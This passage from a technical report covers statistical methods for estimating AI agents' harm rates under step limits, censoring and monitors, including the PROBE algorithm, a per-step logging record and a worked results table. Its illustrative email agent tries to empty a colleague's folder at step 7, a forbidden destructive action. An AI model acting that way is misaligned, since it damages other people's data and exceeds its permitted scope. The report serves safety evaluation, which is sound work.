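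90% − √((2γ² + 5) × ln(1/δ) / n)

where n is the number of calibration prompts and γ is the largest weight. In the example, n is 2,000 and γ is 4. With δ = 5%, the guaranteed coverage is only about 66%, and it would take 20,000 prompts to raise it to 83%. Actual performance was much better. In an experiment with 99,442 prompts and a small Llama model, coverage stayed close to 90% at every budget. That experiment used about 30 million responses, of which roughly 25 million went into training the prediction model.

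The guarantee holds on average over prompts like those in the calibration set, so it doesn't apply to a group that someone picks out because its bounds are high. It also assumes that the classifier labels responses correctly. But it allows each response to depend on earlier ones, so an evaluator could in principle count agent steps instead of responses and set the harm time to infinity for episodes that finish without harm, though the experiments did not test this.

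### Allocating the budget as tasks arrive

*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) adapts the method to agents whose tasks arrive one at a time. Its algorithm, PROBE, predicts an upper bound on the number of steps an agent will need to succeed, with a target of 90% of tasks succeeding within their bounds. For each task, it randomly selects whether to run the agent up to the bound. If a user has stopped a run early, the organisation can continue it in a sandbox.

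After each task, PROBE calculates an error signal:

signal = M/π + ρ × (1 − O/π)

Here π is the probability of observing the run up to its bound, and ρ is the predicted probability that the agent will miss the bound. O is 1 if the run was observed that far and 0 otherwise, and M is 1 if it was observed and the agent missed. Suppose π is 25% and ρ is 10%. The signal is 0.1 for an unobserved task, 3.7 for an observed miss and −0.3 for an observed success within the bound. If the true probability of a miss is 20%, the average signal is

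0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × (0.2 × 3.7 + 0.8 × (−0.3)) = 0.2

The average is correct even though the prediction of 10% was wrong. A good prediction only reduces the noise. PROBE lengthens later bounds when the signal is above the 10% target and shortens them when it is below. It then sets the next π to reduce the expected shortfall in coverage without exceeding the cumulative budget.

Lotan and colleagues prove that the expected number of extra steps per task stays within the budget. They also prove that, for any fixed number of tasks, average coverage is at least 90% minus a shortfall that can be calculated from the data, with a chosen probability. The part of this shortfall that allows for chance is alone about 25 percentage points with 1,000 tasks, a smallest π of 10% and a 5% risk of error. In experiments on software repair, document search and instruction following, coverage was much closer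 to the target than the guarantee requires, as with the earlier method. PROBE's bounds were also tighter than those from simple weighting.

They suggest that the framework could also be used for unsafe behaviour. However, an upper bound is poorly suited to harm because many episodes never lead to any. If more than 10% of episodes would never lead to harm, no finite upper bound can cover 90% of them. A lower bound is more useful, and for the example agent it corresponds to the 13-step limit calculated earlier for a 10% tolerance.

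### A minimum record for each step

Bouke proposes a record with one row for every attempt in every episode. The table adapts it to this report's terms and adds three items needed for the corrections: the probability of the assigned limit, the resources used so far and any warning signs. The last column shows the email agent at step 7, when it tries to empty a colleague's folder.

| Field | Example |
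|---|---|
| Episode, task, model and software version | Episode 212, invoice task 31 |
| Whether the task is possible within the permitted scope | Yes |
| Limit, unit and whether the agent knows the limit | 15 tool calls, hidden |
| Probability of being assigned this limit | 80% |
| Step number, with tokens and time used | 7; 21,000 tokens; 4 minutes |
| Event at this step | Harm |
| Whether a forbidden attempt took effect | Yes |
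| Whether the agent tried to stop, and whether that worked | No attempt |
| Whether a monitor was present, and whether it only watched or ended the run | None |
| Warning signs before the step | Two failed saves, drive full |
| What followed the first harm | Agent restored the files at step 8 |
| Location of the full transcript | File name |

An episode that reaches its limit has no final event, so its last row has a code for censoring. This code must differ from the codes for errors and for giving up.

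The warning signs make weighting possible if the run later crashes. The evaluator has to choose them in advance or keep transcripts that allow someone to reconstruct them.

Automatic codes can be wrong, so someone should also read a sample of transcripts for each kind of ending. For *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the UK AI Security Institute systematically reviewed 6,390 transcripts and found refusals and faulty tool use that affected the quality of the tests.

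### A results table for the example agent

Suppose the example agent attempts 1,000 different tasks once each, with a hidden limit of 15 tool calls. Each episode stops at the first harm, and the evaluator does not retry errors. The results could look like this.

| | By step 5 | By step 10 | By step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 4.5% | 8.0% | 10.7% |
| 95% interval for harm | 3.4–6.0% | 6.5–9.8% | 8.9–12.8% |
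| Completion | 13.6% | 24.1% | 32.2% |
| Refusal or giving up | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Error | 4.5% | 8.0% | 10.7% |
| Still running | 77.4% | 59.9% | 46.3% |
| Exposure (steps) | 4,500 | 8,000 | 10,700 |
| Worst-case bounds on harm without errors | 4.5–9.0% | 8.0–16.0% | 10.7–21.4% |

A reader can use the last column to calculate all four harm rates in the first section and the ceiling on the harm rate under a longer limit. Dividing harms by exposure gives about one harm per 100 steps at each of the three points, as expected from a constant hazard.

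The intervals account only for chance in the episodes and tasks tested. If the 1,000 episodes had been 20 runs of each of 50 tasks, with a correlation of 0.2 between runs of the same task, the interval at step 15 would widen to about 7% to 16%. The bounds on harm without errors account for the missing outcomes but not for chance, so a cautious reader would widen them too.

### Choosing an estimator

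The right estimator depends on which endings are present and on how people will use the agent.

1. Write down the product's limit and the endings that will occur in real use. Treat those endings as competing events, and treat endings caused only by the test as censoring.
2. If every episode had the same limit and nothing else censored any of them, divide the number of episodes with a harm by the number of episodes that began. Keep completions, final refusals and any errors that will also happen in real use in the denominator.
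3. If the limits varied at random, use the Kaplan–Meier method when only harm can end an episode, and the Aalen–Johansen estimator when completion or another competing event can. If some tasks had a better chance of a long limit than others, weight each episode by the recorded probabilities.
4. If errors, timeouts or monitor stops censored some episodes, calculate the worst-case bounds first. For the example agent, bounds of 10.7% and 21.4% would support release under a threshold of 25%, but would not settle the question under a threshold of 15%. In that case, weight the remaining episodes using the logged warning signs, or resume a random sample of the stopped ones. If the product will have no monitor, run the test again without it.
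5. If people will use the agent for longer than the longest limit tested, extend a random subset of episodes. If that is impossible, report a range based on several hazard curves.
6. If the results influenced when the whole evaluation stopped, use a correction or an anytime-valid interval that suits the stopping rule. If no rule existed beforehand, report every look at the data and confirm the rate with a new set of episodes of fixed size.
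7. Calculate the intervals by resampling whole tasks, so that repeated runs of one task do not count as independent evidence.
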